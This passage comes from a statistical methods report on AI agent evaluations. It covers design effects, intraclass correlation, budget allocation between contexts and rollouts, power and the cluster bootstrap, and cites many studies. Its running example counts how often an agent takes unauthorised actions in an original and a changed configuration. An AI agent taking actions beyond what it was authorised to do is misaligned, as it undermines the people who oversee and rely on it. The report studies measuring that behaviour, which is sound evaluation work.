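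Two details of the method used by Mustahsan and colleagues affect how far others should copy it. Their estimate of the variance between questions omits the noise subtraction described above. The estimate for GPT-4o on level 3 falls from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean, but the missing subtraction would produce much the same pattern. The remaining bias is small with 64 runs. Their printed formula for the standard error of the accuracy treats all runs as independent, which would give an interval of about 5.4% to 7.8% for GPT-4o on level 3. They report 1.0% to 12.2%, roughly what 26 independent questions would give, so they seem not to have used the printed formula for their results.

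The correlation can be even higher when the members of a group are variants of one problem. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions derived from each maintenance rule. Across 30 models, the ICC within rules ranged from 0.872 to 0.914, which gives a design effect of about 40. For a model that answers 75% of the questions correctly, accounting for this correlation widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

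### Unequal numbers, negative estimates and small samples

Contexts often have different numbers of rollouts, for example because some rollouts crash. For the pooled mean, the correct replacement for *K* in the design effect is then the sum of the squared numbers of rollouts per context, divided by the total number of rollouts. This is always at least as large as the average number per context, which textbook formulas commonly use.

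Suppose the evaluator had run 18 rollouts from each of five contexts and 2 from each of the other five. The average number of rollouts per context is still 10, but the correct group size to use in the design effect is (5 × 18² + 5 × 2²)/100 = 16.4. With the same ρ, the design effect rises to 9.8 and the effective sample size falls from 16 to 10. Milder imbalance has a smaller effect. *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* reports that several studies found unequal group sizes had little effect on a trial's ability to detect differences when the standard deviation of the sizes was below about 0.3 times their average. At 0.3, the effective sample size in this example would be 15.

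Averaging the ten context rates with equal weight gives an effective size of about 14 in the uneven design, better than the 10 from pooling. It also keeps the estimand fixed. The pooled mean gives more weight to contexts with more rollouts, and if rollouts crash more often where the agent misbehaves, this biases the rate. (The analysis of variance needs its own adjustment. In the estimate of τ², the evaluator replaces *K* with the total number of rollouts minus the 16.4 computed above, divided by *C* − 1, which here gives 9.3.)

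The estimate of ρ is negative whenever the between-context mean square is smaller than the within-context one. The lowest possible value is −1/(*K* − 1), or −0.11 with ten rollouts per context. If the true ρ is zero, a study with ten contexts and ten rollouts from each produces a negative estimate slightly more than half the time, so a negative estimate is rarely a sign of an error. The usual practice is to set it to zero, which keeps the effective sample size from exceeding the number of rollouts. Zhang and Martinez do the same thing by limiting the design effect to a minimum of one. A clearly negative estimate in a large study is a reason to check the software, because rollouts that divide a fixed set of random draws among themselves can differ from one another more than independent rollouts would.

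With only ten contexts, the estimate of ρ is itself very uncertain. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* uses a large-sample approximation by Smith to compute confidence intervals for ICCs. When all contexts have the same number of rollouts, the standard error of the estimate under this approximation is

SE(ρ) = (1 − ρ)(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)/*K* × √(2/(*C* − 1) + 2/(*C*(*K* − 1)))

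For the original arm, the standard error of ρ is 0.13, so the 95% interval for ρruns from about 0.32 to 0.83, and the effective sample size falls from 26 to 12 across that interval. This range is rough because the approximation assumes many contexts and normally distributed scores. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03 for a reported ICC, which would take about 170 contexts at a ρ of 0.57 with ten rollouts per context.

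An evaluator should therefore write "about 16", without decimals. The effective size also cannot replace the number of trials in every formula. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated texts grouped by author and found that accurate intervals required adjusting the degrees of freedom as well as the sample size. In the example, ten contexts leave nine degrees of freedom, whatever the effective size. The section on intervals explains further problems with using 16 in an exact binomial interval.

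### Each statistic has its own effective size

The effective size of 16 applies to the rate of unauthorised actions in the original arm. In the changed arm, ρ is 0.43 and the effective size is about 21, although the contexts and the number of rollouts are the same.

The effective sample size is much larger for the difference between the arms than for either arm's rate. Subtracting each context's changed rate from its original rate gives 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. These ten differences have a mean of 0.14 and a sample variance of 0.0627, so the standard error of the mean is √(0.0627/10) ≈ 0.079. The pooled calculation in the first section gave a standard error of 0.066. The variance of the mean difference is therefore 1.45 times the pooled estimate, and the 100 rollouts in each arm are equivalent to 69 independent ones.

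The standard error is smaller because both arms run in the same contexts. A context with a high rate in one arm tends to have a high rate in the other, so subtracting the rates removes the variation they share. Combining the two arms' separate standard errors ignores this correlation and gives 0.16, twice the correct figure.

*Who Gets Named* adjusted its standard errors for the design effect when comparing groups of prompts, but not when comparing models. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, for a total of 2,400 responses. The ICC within prompts was 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size to 407. Because every model answered every prompt, differences between prompts cancelled out when comparing models. Dividing the sample size by the design effect would have made the standard errors for those comparisons larger, when they should have been smaller.

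A study that compares two conditions can also define ρ on the differences between paired rollouts, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does for repeated pairs of runs on programming tasks. In the ten-context example, pairing each original rollout with a changed one from the same context gives a ρ of about 0.15 and a design effect of 2.4, so the 100 pairs are equivalent to about 42 independent pairs. This is consistent with the effective size of 69, because 42 pairs, each from a different context, would estimate the difference as precisely as 69 rollouts per arm that all came from different contexts. Anyone publishing an effective sample size therefore needs to state which statistic it applies to and what kind of independent observation it counts.

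## Dividing the budget between contexts and rollouts

In the ten-context example, the 40% rate has a standard error of 0.126, which is too large for most purposes. An evaluator who can afford a bigger study has to choose between more contexts and more rollouts from each one. The variance of the mean rate shows what each would achieve. With *C* contexts and *K* rollouts from each, it is

τ²/*C* + σ²/(*CK*)

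where τ² is the variance between contexts and σ² the variance within them. More contexts reduce both terms, while more rollouts per context reduce only the second. With the example's estimates, τ² ≈ 0.147 and σ² ≈ 0.109, four possible designs compare as follows.

| Contexts × rollouts | Total rollouts | Between-context term | Within-context term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 0.0147 | 0.0011 | 0.126 |
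| 10 × 100 | 1,000 | 0.0147 | 0.0001 | 0.122 |
| 20 × 5 | 100 | 0.0073 | 0.0011 | 0.092 |
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 | 0.051 |

For an evaluation with 100 rollouts from ten contexts, running ten times as many rollouts from the same contexts lowers the standard error by 3%, while spreading the original 100 over 100 contexts lowers it by 60%. The within-context term of the variance depends only on the total number of rollouts, so Mustahsan and colleagues advise evaluators with a fixed number of runs to use as many questions as possible and add repeats only when the questions run out.

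### When a context costs more than a rollout

That advice assumes that a run costs the same wherever it starts. But a new context usually costs more than another rollout from a saved one. Let *c* be the cost of a context and *s* the cost of a rollout, in tokens, money or hours. A budget *B* then buys *B*/(*c* + *Ks*) contexts, and the variance becomes

(τ² + σ²/*K*)(*c* + *Ks*)/*B*

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on *K*. One, τ²*sK*, grows with *K*, and the other, σ²*c*/*K*, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

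*K* = √((*c*/*s*) × (σ²/τ²))

*Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) gives the same result for the size of therapy groups in medical trials, with (1 − ρ)/ρ in place of σ²/τ². In the example, if a context uses as much of the budget as 20 rollouts, *K* = √(20 × 0.741) ≈ 3.9, or about four rollouts per context. The size of the budget doesn't affect *K*, only the number of contexts.

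The formula can give impossible answers. *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), a set of lecture notes, recommends taking one observation per group if the result is below one, and using every group if the plan calls for more groups than exist.

A small error in *K* raises the variance only slightly. With three or five rollouts per context instead of four, the variance is 1% above its minimum for the same budget. It is 13% above with ten and 29% above with one. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* has a similar example from medicine, where a subject costs 60 and each measurement 10. The formula gives 3.74 measurements per subject. The study would cost 8,400 with four measurements per subject, 8,640 with three and 12,180 with one.

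Rounding can matter as much as the choice of *K*. With a budget equivalent to 300 rollouts, four rollouts per context allow 12 contexts and leave the equivalent of 12 rollouts unused, for a standard error of 0.120. Running five rollouts in each of the 12 contexts uses the whole budget and lowers the standard error to 0.119. Thirteen contexts with three rollouts each also give 0.119.

### Why differences justify more rollouts

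The same formula works for the difference between the arms, but with different variances. The between-context variance now measures how much the benefit of removing the sentence varies from one context to another. The within-context variance is the sum over both arms, 0.1089 + 0.1156 ≈ 0.224. The ten observed differences have a sample variance of 0.0627, but this includes noise from estimating each arm's mean with only ten rollouts per context. The noise contributes 0.224/10 ≈ 0.022, and subtracting it leaves a between-context variance of about 0.040.

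Each increase in *K* now costs two rollouts, one in each arm, so the cost ratio halves from 20 to 10:

*K* per arm = √(10 × 0.224/0.040) ≈ 7.5

Seven and eight rollouts per arm are equally good. The ten per arm in the example are nearly as good, with a variance for the difference only 2% above the minimum.

Estimating a difference takes more rollouts per context because subtracting one arm from the other removes much of the variation between contexts but none of the noise. The variances of the true rates in the two arms are about 0.147 and 0.087, and the covariance between these rates is about 0.097, so the variance of the effect is 0.147 + 0.087 − 2 × 0.097 = 0.040. The noise variances add because the two arms use separate random draws, though sharing draws between arms can cancel some of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds the same pattern when comparing models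 on the same questions, where the noise from a model's varying answers is typically greater than the noise from the choice of questions.

| Cost of a context, in rollouts | Best *K* for one arm's rate | Best *K* per arm for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 7 or 8 |
| 100 | 9 | 17 |

If contexts are easy to obtain, a study of differences should still use many of them. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) compared planning all of an agent's web searches in advance with adapting them to earlier results. The questions came from public datasets, so adding a question required only more runs. The study tested three designs that each used about 34 million tokens, and measured the standard error of the difference in answer quality on a 100-point scale.

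| Questions | Search runs per question | Answers per search run | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions was the most precise when Ning and colleagues measured the budget in tokens. When they measured it in money, that design was still more precise than the one with three search runs, as long as searches cost no more than $1 per thousand. But the data were inconclusive on whether it was more precise than the design with five answers, which made fewer than half as many searches. An evaluator should therefore measure the budget in whatever unit limits the study.

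### Resampling when the contexts are fixed in number

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* asks how much repeated answers help when the number of questions can't change. It assumes that a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so τ² is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Moving from one answer per question to *K* answers multiplies the variance of the mean score by

(1/12 + 1/(6*K*))/(1/12 + 1/6) = (1 + 2/*K*)/3

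Sampling *K* answers per question instead of one multiplies the variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*. When difficulty is evenly spread, ρ is 1/3, so two answers per question remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and six remove five-ninths. No number of answers can remove more than two-thirds. With the example's ρ of 0.57, repeated rollouts can remove at most 43%.

### Why not lower the temperature?

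*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against setting the temperature to zero as a substitute for repeated rollouts, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Temperature zero removes the noise from random token choices, but it can increase the variance between questions. In the paper's true-or-false example, it triples that variance, and the total variance with one answer per question is 1/4 either way. With several answers per question, the variance is higher at temperature zero, because averaging can reduce noise within a question but not differences between questions.

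In the paper's second example, setting the temperature to zero also biases the score. The chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, so the average score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, which raises the average to 75% and increases the variance between questions about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

In the ten-context example, the same rounding would turn every rate above 50% into 100% and every other rate into zero. The original arm would still average 40%, but its standard error would rise from 0.126 to 0.163. The changed arm would fall from 26% to 20%, and the evaluator would miss unauthorised actions in contexts where they are possible but unlikely. A real agent takes many steps, so temperature zero might not select the more common outcome of a whole rollout. Either way, the resulting rate would describe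 a different configuration from the one the evaluator set out to test.

Ning and colleagues tested the idea directly by holding the retrieved documents fixed and changing only the temperature of the model that wrote the final answer. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but it did not make the comparison more precise. The standard error barely changed, going from 2.36 to 2.38 points.

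### How many contexts a study needs

The power of a study is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the number of contexts as

*C* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the effect + within-context variance/*K*)/δ²

where δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect. To detect a fall of 14 percentage points with seven rollouts per arm, the evaluator in the example needs 7.84 × (0.040 + 0.224/7)/0.14² ≈ 29 contexts. This uses the normal distribution. A *t*-test, which allows for estimating the variance from the same data, needs about two more.

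The formula can also be solved for the smallest effect that a planned study can reliably detect. Ten contexts with ten rollouts per arm have 80% power only for differences of at least 22 points. Unlimited rollouts would lower this to 18 points, so detecting an effect of 14 points with the same power requires more contexts. Raudenbush and Liu (2000), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials*, describe the same limitation in trials that compare two treatments at each of several sites. If the effect varies between sites, adding participants at the same sites brings power towards a limit below 100%, while adding sites brings it towards 100%.

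Repeats help more when noise dominates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculates that with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The paper uses 1/9 for the variance of the true differences, but its stated assumptions imply 1/12, which gives 12.9 and 6.8 points.)

### When many rollouts per context are right

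If the claim concerns a single context, other contexts provide no information about it. Ten rollouts from context 4 give a rate of 60% with a margin of error of about 30 points. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 370 rollouts.

If the claim covers a fixed list of contexts, the evaluator can also give them unequal numbers of rollouts. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes running a small pilot on every question, then allocating further samples in proportion to each question's estimated standard deviation, a rule known as Neyman allocation. If the observed rates in the original arm were the true ones, the best allocation of 100 rollouts would be about 21 each for contexts 4 and 5, 17 each for contexts 3 and 6, 13 each for contexts 2 and 7, and none for the rest. This would lower the standard error for these ten contexts from 0.031 to 0.024. A small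 pilot can make a context look constant when it isn't, so every context should receive some rollouts in the second round too.

Repeats also show how precise an estimate for a fixed list is. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, and want the average over all 4,400 runs. If every task's five runs agree, one run per task gives the exact average, but the evaluator can't tell from single runs whether they agree. They therefore run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, and use the number of disagreements to bound the error. They tested this on recorded results from 16 model configurations. For 15 of the 16, their intervals were narrower on average than those from the same number of randomly chosen runs, with a median reduction of 31%.

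A rare action may also call for many rollouts. If an agent takes it 1% of the time in every context, ten rollouts have about a 10% chance of showing it, and it takes 299 to have a 95% chance. These can all come from a few contexts, because every context has the same rate. But the overall rate would also be 1% if the agent always took the action in one context out of a hundred and never in the others. Ten contexts would then have about a 10% chance of including one where the agent takes the action, however many rollouts the evaluator ran. If the evaluator doesn't know which case applies, it is safer to spread the rollouts over many contexts.

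Finally, an evaluator may want to know how much an effect differs between contexts. With ten rollouts per arm, the difference in a single context has a standard error of about 0.15, so the observed fall of 0.1 in context 6 could easily be noise. Raudenbush and Liu show that the best design for estimating an average effect can be poor for detecting variation in it. In one of their examples, a site costs as much as 20 participants, and the best design for the average has eight sites with 40 participants each. That design has 71% power to detect an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations but only 22% power to detect that the effect varies between sites. Detecting the variation generally takes more participants per site.

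### Planning from a poor pilot

All these calculations need variances that the evaluator doesn't know in advance and usually estimates from a pilot. The pilot must include several rollouts per context, because one rollout per context can't separate τ² from σ². Even two may be too few. When Ning and colleagues ran two searches per question on 48 questions, they attributed 69.5% of the variance to questions and 16.5% to search runs. With five searches on the same questions, the shares were 31.6% and 55.0%, which would more than double the recommended *K*.

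A pilot with few contexts can be just as misleading. Contexts 1 and 4 account for almost 80% of the variation in the ten observed differences. If the pilot had contained only the other eight, the estimated variance of the effect would have been negative. If it were then set to zero, the formula would give an unlimited number of rollouts per context. An evaluator should therefore set an upper limit on *K* before the pilot.

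*K* only needs to be roughly right. The rough 95% interval for the example's ρ runs from 0.32 to 0.83, which puts the best *K* for the original arm's rate between two and seven. Choosing four raises the estimate's variance by at most 5% over the best *K* for any ρ in that interval. The number of contexts is much more sensitive to ρ. For the same total variance and precision, a study with four rollouts per context needs almost 80% more contexts if ρ is 0.83 than if it is 0.32.

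Candel and van Breukelen handle this uncertainty with a "maximin" design. The planner lists the designs the budget allows and a plausible range for each unknown variance, finds the worst case for each design, and picks the design whose worst case is best. For a paired difference, the worst case has the largest plausible variances. If the evaluator in the example thinks the variance of the effect could be 0.080 instead of 0.040, detecting a fall of 14 points with seven rollouts per arm takes about 45 contexts instead of 29. The maximin approach protects the study's power, but Candel and van Breukelen acknowledge that planning for an unlikely extreme can make a study expensive.

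A simpler method doesn't require splitting the variance. If the main study uses the same *K* as the pilot, its standard error should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of contexts. The difference in the example has a standard error of 0.079 with ten contexts, so reaching 0.05 takes 10 × (0.079/0.05)² ≈ 25 contexts. Ning and colleagues used this rule to predict the standard errors of their three designs from an earlier set of 96 questions. Its predictions were all within 3.5%, and those of the full variance model were within 4.0%. The rule worked even though two of the designs changed the number of search runs or answers per question, but a larger change in *K* could make it inaccurate.

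The evaluator can also update the plan partway through by drawing contexts in random batches and recalculating the variances before deciding how many more to add. Medical researchers call this an internal pilot. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, nobody has established how early in a trial an interim estimate of the ICC is stable enough to use.

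## Resampling whole contexts to get a confidence interval

The bootstrap in the first section drew single scores from the original arm, ignoring which context each score came from, so it gave the pooled standard error of 0.049. Drawing whole contexts keeps that information.

### The procedure

This method is called the cluster bootstrap. With *C* contexts, it works as follows:

1. Draw *C* contexts at random with replacement, so that some may appear several times and others not at all.
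2. For each context drawn, keep all its rollouts in both arms. If a context appears twice, include its rollouts twice.
3. Compute the whole statistic from this new data set, exactly as for the real data.
4. Save the result and repeat steps 1 to 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the saved results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval, and the standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

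In pseudocode, for the difference between the arms:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    drawn = C context numbers, chosen at random with replacement
    original = average of original_rate[i] for every i in drawn
    changed  = average of changed_rate[i] for every i in drawn
    save (original - changed)
interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the saved values
```

Suppose the computer draws contexts 1, 1, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 in one replicate. Contexts 2 and 5 are missing, and 1 and 4 count twice. The original arm now has 10 + 10 + 8 + 6 + 6 + 2 + 1 = 43 unauthorised actions in 100 rollouts, and the changed arm has 3 + 3 + 8 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 18. The difference is 25 percentage points, compared with 14 in the real data. It is larger because the sentence had its greatest effects in the two contexts that count twice.

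The pseudocode uses only each context's two rates, which the evaluator can compute once before the loop. *Fast cluster bootstrap methods for linear regression models* (MacKinnon, 2021) uses the same shortcut for regression, replacing the individual observations with sums of squares and products within each cluster.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) applied the cluster bootstrap to a larger study, *MISLEADQA*, which gave six language models 959 multiple-choice questions along with short passages that could mislead them. Some questions came from the same source, such as one state's minimum-wage records, so they grouped the questions into 489 clusters and drew 489 clusters in each of 10,000 replicates. They used the same draws for every model and type of passage, which kept all comparisons paired. False passages misled the models 46.1 percentage points more often than true passages about something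 else, such as a different year.

This method is also called a block bootstrap, with each context as a block. The name comes from research on time series, where a block is a run of consecutive observations. The section on related contexts covers blocks of consecutive steps. *A Semiparametric Block Bootstrap for Clustered Data* (Chambers and Chandra, 2011) also treats each cluster as a block.

### Reading the percentile interval

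A percentile interval runs between two percentiles of the saved results. For the difference between the arms, the example is small enough to calculate the percentiles exactly instead of simulating them. About 2.6% of all possible draws give a difference of 1 point or less, and 2.4% give 31 points or more, so the 95% interval runs from 1 to 30 points. The 95% interval for the original arm's rate runs from about 17% to 64%.

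Wang and colleagues used wider intervals of 97.5% for their two main comparisons because testing two things raises the chance of a false result. Each interval ran from the 1.25th to the 98.75th percentile. For the 46.1-point difference, the interval was 41.9 to 50.0 points.

A percentile interval doesn't have to be symmetric around the estimate, and it can't include impossible values such as a negative rate. Its ends can also be converted directly to other scales. If an evaluator converts every replicate from a rate to odds, the ends of the new interval are the old ends converted to odds.

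But the interval can only reflect the contexts in the sample. In the example, no context has a higher rate in the changed arm, so no replicate can produce a negative difference. A replicate's difference is exactly zero only if it omits contexts 1, 2, 4 and 6, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The percentile interval therefore excludes zero, whereas the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives −1.5 to 29.5 points. This doesn't prove an effect, because percentile intervals from only ten contexts are usually too narrow.

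### Why the standard error is slightly too small

For the original arm, the cluster bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.119, the same as the clustered formula before its correction for few contexts. The corrected figure is 0.126. Each draw picks one of the *C* observed rates with equal probability. If *S* is the sum of the squared distances of these rates from their mean, the variance of one draw is *S*/*C*, and the variance of the mean of *C* draws is

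*S*/*C*²

The usual formula first computes the sample variance, *S*/(*C* − 1), and then divides by *C*:

*S*/(*C*(*C* − 1))

The ratio of the first variance to the second is (*C* − 1)/*C*, so the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of

√((*C* − 1)/*C*)

With ten contexts this factor is √0.9 ≈ 0.949, and 0.126 × 0.949 ≈ 0.119. Dividing the bootstrap standard error by this factor makes the same correction as multiplying the clustered formula's result by √(10/9). For an average over contexts, drawing *C* − 1 contexts in each replicate also removes the discrepancy.

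### Should the rollouts be resampled too?

A two-stage bootstrap first draws contexts, then draws rollouts with replacement within each one. For the difference between the two arms, the second stage resamples each arm's rollouts separately because the arms used separate random draws. The table compares the standard errors for the example.

| Method | Standard error, original arm | Standard error, difference |
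|---|---|---|
| Resample single rollouts | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| Resample contexts | 0.119 | 0.075 |
| Resample contexts, then rollouts within them | 0.123 | 0.088 |
| Formula based on the ten contexts | 0.126 | 0.079 |

*Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (Loy and Korobova, 2021) recommends choosing a resampling scheme that mimics how the data arose. In its example of students in schools, researchers who pick schools at random and observe every student should resample only schools. If the schools are fixed and the students are a random sample, they should resample only students within schools. If both are random samples, they should resample at both levels.

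Their second case matches an evaluator who wants conclusions about just these ten contexts. Resampling rollouts within each context gives a standard error of 0.031 for the original arm, close to the 0.033 calculated earlier. (The small gap comes from the same kind of factor, with ten rollouts in place of ten contexts.)

Their third case seems to match an evaluator who samples contexts from a log and then runs random rollouts. But the two-stage bootstrap then counts the rollout noise twice. The variance of the observed rates, τ² + σ²/*K*, already includes this noise, so resampling contexts reproduces it. Resampling the rollouts adds the noise again:

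| Source of variance in the mean | True variance | Contexts only | Contexts, then rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between contexts | τ²/*C* | τ²/*C* | τ²/*C* |
| Rollout noise | σ²/(*CK*) | σ²/(*CK*) | about 2σ²/(*CK*) |

This table leaves out the factor (*C* − 1)/*C*. For the difference between the arms, resampling contexts gives a variance of 0.0056, and the second stage adds 0.0020. The total is 0.0077, which gives a standard error of 0.088, larger than the 0.079 from the formula.

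In the original arm, the two-stage result of 0.123 happens to be closer to the formula than the one-stage result of 0.119 because two errors partly cancel. The small number of contexts makes the standard error too small, and the extra noise makes it too large. Adding more contexts removes only the first error. With hundreds of contexts like these and still ten rollouts per arm, the two-stage standard error for the difference would be about 15% too large. Running more rollouts per context would reduce this excess.

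Statistical theory also supports resampling only the contexts. *Bootstrapping clustered data* (Field and Welsh, 2007) proves that the cluster bootstrap gives consistent variance estimates under a random-effect model, the type this report has used for contexts. Consistent estimates approach the true variance as the sample grows. The cluster bootstrap is also consistent under a transformation model, which produces correlated scores by combining independent errors. So is a residual bootstrap, which resamples the errors left over after fitting a model.

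Field and Welsh also found that comparing the distribution of the resampled observations with that of the real ones isn't a useful way to judge consistency. This weakens the case for choosing a resampling scheme because it mimics the data collection. Ren, Lai and colleagues (2010), in *Nonparametric bootstrapping for hierarchical data*, likewise proved that resampling only the highest level and keeping everything below it intact is better than resampling lower levels.

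The second stage can cause larger errors when the statistic measures variation, as the ICC does. Chambers and Chandra describe a related method that splits each score into a cluster average and a deviation from it, resamples both, and adds them together. They note that its intervals are consistent only if the averages and deviations are first rescaled to match the estimated variances. The cluster averages vary too much because they already contain noise from within the clusters.

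Tho, Chambers and Welsh (2025), in *Adjusted Random Effect Block Bootstraps for Highly Unbalanced Clustered Data*, measured the effect of rescaling in 500 simulated data sets, each with 100 clusters of seven observations. They computed 95% intervals for the ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster variance, which determines the ICC. The true ratio was 0.25, equivalent to an ICC of 0.2. With normally distributed data, the intervals contained the true ratio 24% of the time without rescaling, 95% with rescaling, and 93% with the ordinary cluster bootstrap. For the model's intercept, all three methods had coverage close to 95%. An evaluator who tests a two-stage method only on means could therefore miss badly wrong intervals for the ICC.

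### A two-stage bootstrap over 53 people

Ding (2026) used two-stage resampling in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a study of whether a model's answers are more likely to be correct when it gives the same answer repeatedly. The data came from 53 people in a graduate course, whom Ding calls runners. Each ran models on assigned science and mathematics questions and collected 50 answers per question.

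Ding resampled the 53 runners, then the questions within each runner, and repeated this 2,000 times to get percentile intervals. The correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, and every interval excluded zero. Each runner worked on only one of three comparisons, so each correlation relied on just 17 or 18 runners.

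The second stage probably counts some of the variation between questions twice, which would make the intervals too wide. But different runners often answered the same questions, so the runners weren't fully independent, which could make the intervals too narrow. Ding acknowledges the shared questions and also resampled by question instead of by runner. All twelve correlations again stayed above zero, which supports the conclusion better than either set of intervals alone. But the intervals differed considerably. For the highest correlation, 0.59, the interval was 0.37 to 0.75 when resampling runners and questions, and 0.53 to 0.65 when resampling by question.

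### Unequal numbers of rollouts

When contexts have different numbers of rollouts, the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each context. Suppose the evaluator in the example ran 30 rollouts from context 1 in the original arm instead of 10, and all 30 contained an unauthorised action. The ten context rates haven't changed, so their average is still 40%. But pooling the rollouts gives 60 unauthorised actions in 120 rollouts, or 50%.

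The first figure estimates the average rate across contexts. The second estimates the rate across rollouts, a quarter of which come from context 1. That weighting is meaningful only if the rollout counts reflect something real, such as how often each decision occurs in ordinary use. Here, the evaluator chose to run more rollouts from context 1, so the average across contexts is the better summary. If the evaluator knows how often each decision occurs, weighting the contexts by those frequencies is better than relying on the rollout counts.

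Published results can mix the two kinds of weighting. Ding reports that when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on a set of graduate-level science questions, its majority answer was wrong in 48% of cases. This figure counts each runner's result for a question separately, so questions that more runners attempted have more influence. Ding also reports that 28% of the questions produced a confident wrong answer for every runner who tried them, counting each question once. Ding states the weighting for each figure, so readers can see that the denominators differ.

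An evaluator who pools the rollouts has to recalculate the denominator in every replicate. Loy and Korobova note that the total sample size can change when the clusters differ in size. In the replicate drawn earlier, context 1 appears twice, so the original arm has 60 + 80 = 140 rollouts and 83 unauthorised actions, for a rate of 59%. Code that divided by the original 120 would give 69%. If a replicate contained context 1 ten times, the same code would give 250%. Across all replicates, the fixed denominator gives a standard error of 0.23 instead of about 0.15.

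The denominator can vary even when every context has the same number of rollouts, because some statistics apply only to a subset of the data. Wang and colleagues measured how often a passage misled each model on questions the model had answered correctly without it. This left 388 to 512 questions, depending on the model. In each replicate, they weighted each eligible question by the number of times its cluster appeared in the draw, in both the numerator and the denominator.

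A replicate may contain no eligible observations. Wang and colleagues then treat the rate as undefined, not as zero, and leave the replicate out of the interval for that statistic. None of their 10,000 replicates had this problem for the two main comparisons. If many replicates are undefined, the remaining ones no longer represent the full range of possible samples, so the evaluator should report how many were left out.

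### Statistics that are not means

The same procedure works for many other statistics, provided the evaluator recomputes the entire statistic from each replicate. In the example, the relative fall in unauthorised actions is 1 − 26/40 = 35%. In the replicate above, with ten rollouts per context, it is 1 − 18/43 ≈ 58%. Averaging the relative falls from each context would give a different statistic, and the relative fall is undefined in contexts 8, 9 and 10, where both rates are zero.

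The median context rate in the original arm is 30%, halfway between the rates of contexts 5 and 6. In the replicate it is 40%. The median of so few contexts can take only a small number of values, so its bootstrap interval will be rough.

The share of contexts with at least one bad rollout needs more care because, like the flagging rate in the section on independent observations, it rises with the number of rollouts *K*. If a context has *y* bad rollouts out of *n*, the probability that a random selection of *k* of them includes at least one bad one is

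1 − C(*n* − *y*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* rollouts from *n*. Averaging this over the ten contexts estimates what the evaluator would have found with fewer rollouts:

| Rollouts per context | Contexts with at least one unauthorised action, original arm | Changed arm | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 26% | 14 |
| 2 | 51% | 38% | 13 |
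| 5 | 63% | 54% | 9 |
| 10 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

With one rollout, the statistic equals the ordinary rate. With ten, it is the flagging rate from the earlier section, and the difference disappears. An evaluator who publishes this statistic should fix *k* in advance and report it. If contexts have different numbers of rollouts, the formula makes them comparable, as long as *k* is no larger than the smallest number of rollouts in any context.

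The same issue affects Ding's results. GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer for every runner on 28% of the science questions and for at least one runner on 50%. Between one and nine runners attempted each question under the same conditions, 2.5 on average. Having more runners per question could lower the first percentage and raise the second, but never the reverse, even if the model's behavior didn't change.

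A two-stage bootstrap also biases the share of contexts with at least one unauthorised action downward. In the original arm, context 7 has one unauthorised action in ten rollouts. Resampling those rollouts omits it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the context then no longer counts towards the share. A context with no unauthorised actions can never gain one, so nothing offsets these losses. The share is 70% in both arms of the real data, but its average across replicates is 65% in the original arm and 59% in the changed arm. The drop is larger in the changed arm because three of its contexts have only one unauthorised action each, so the second stage creates a six-point difference that isn't in the data.

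Resampling only contexts avoids this bias. However, in this example every replicate gives a difference of exactly zero, so the interval has no width. This shows only that none of the ten sampled contexts had an unauthorised action in one arm but not the other, not that the evaluator knows the difference precisely.

### Common coding errors

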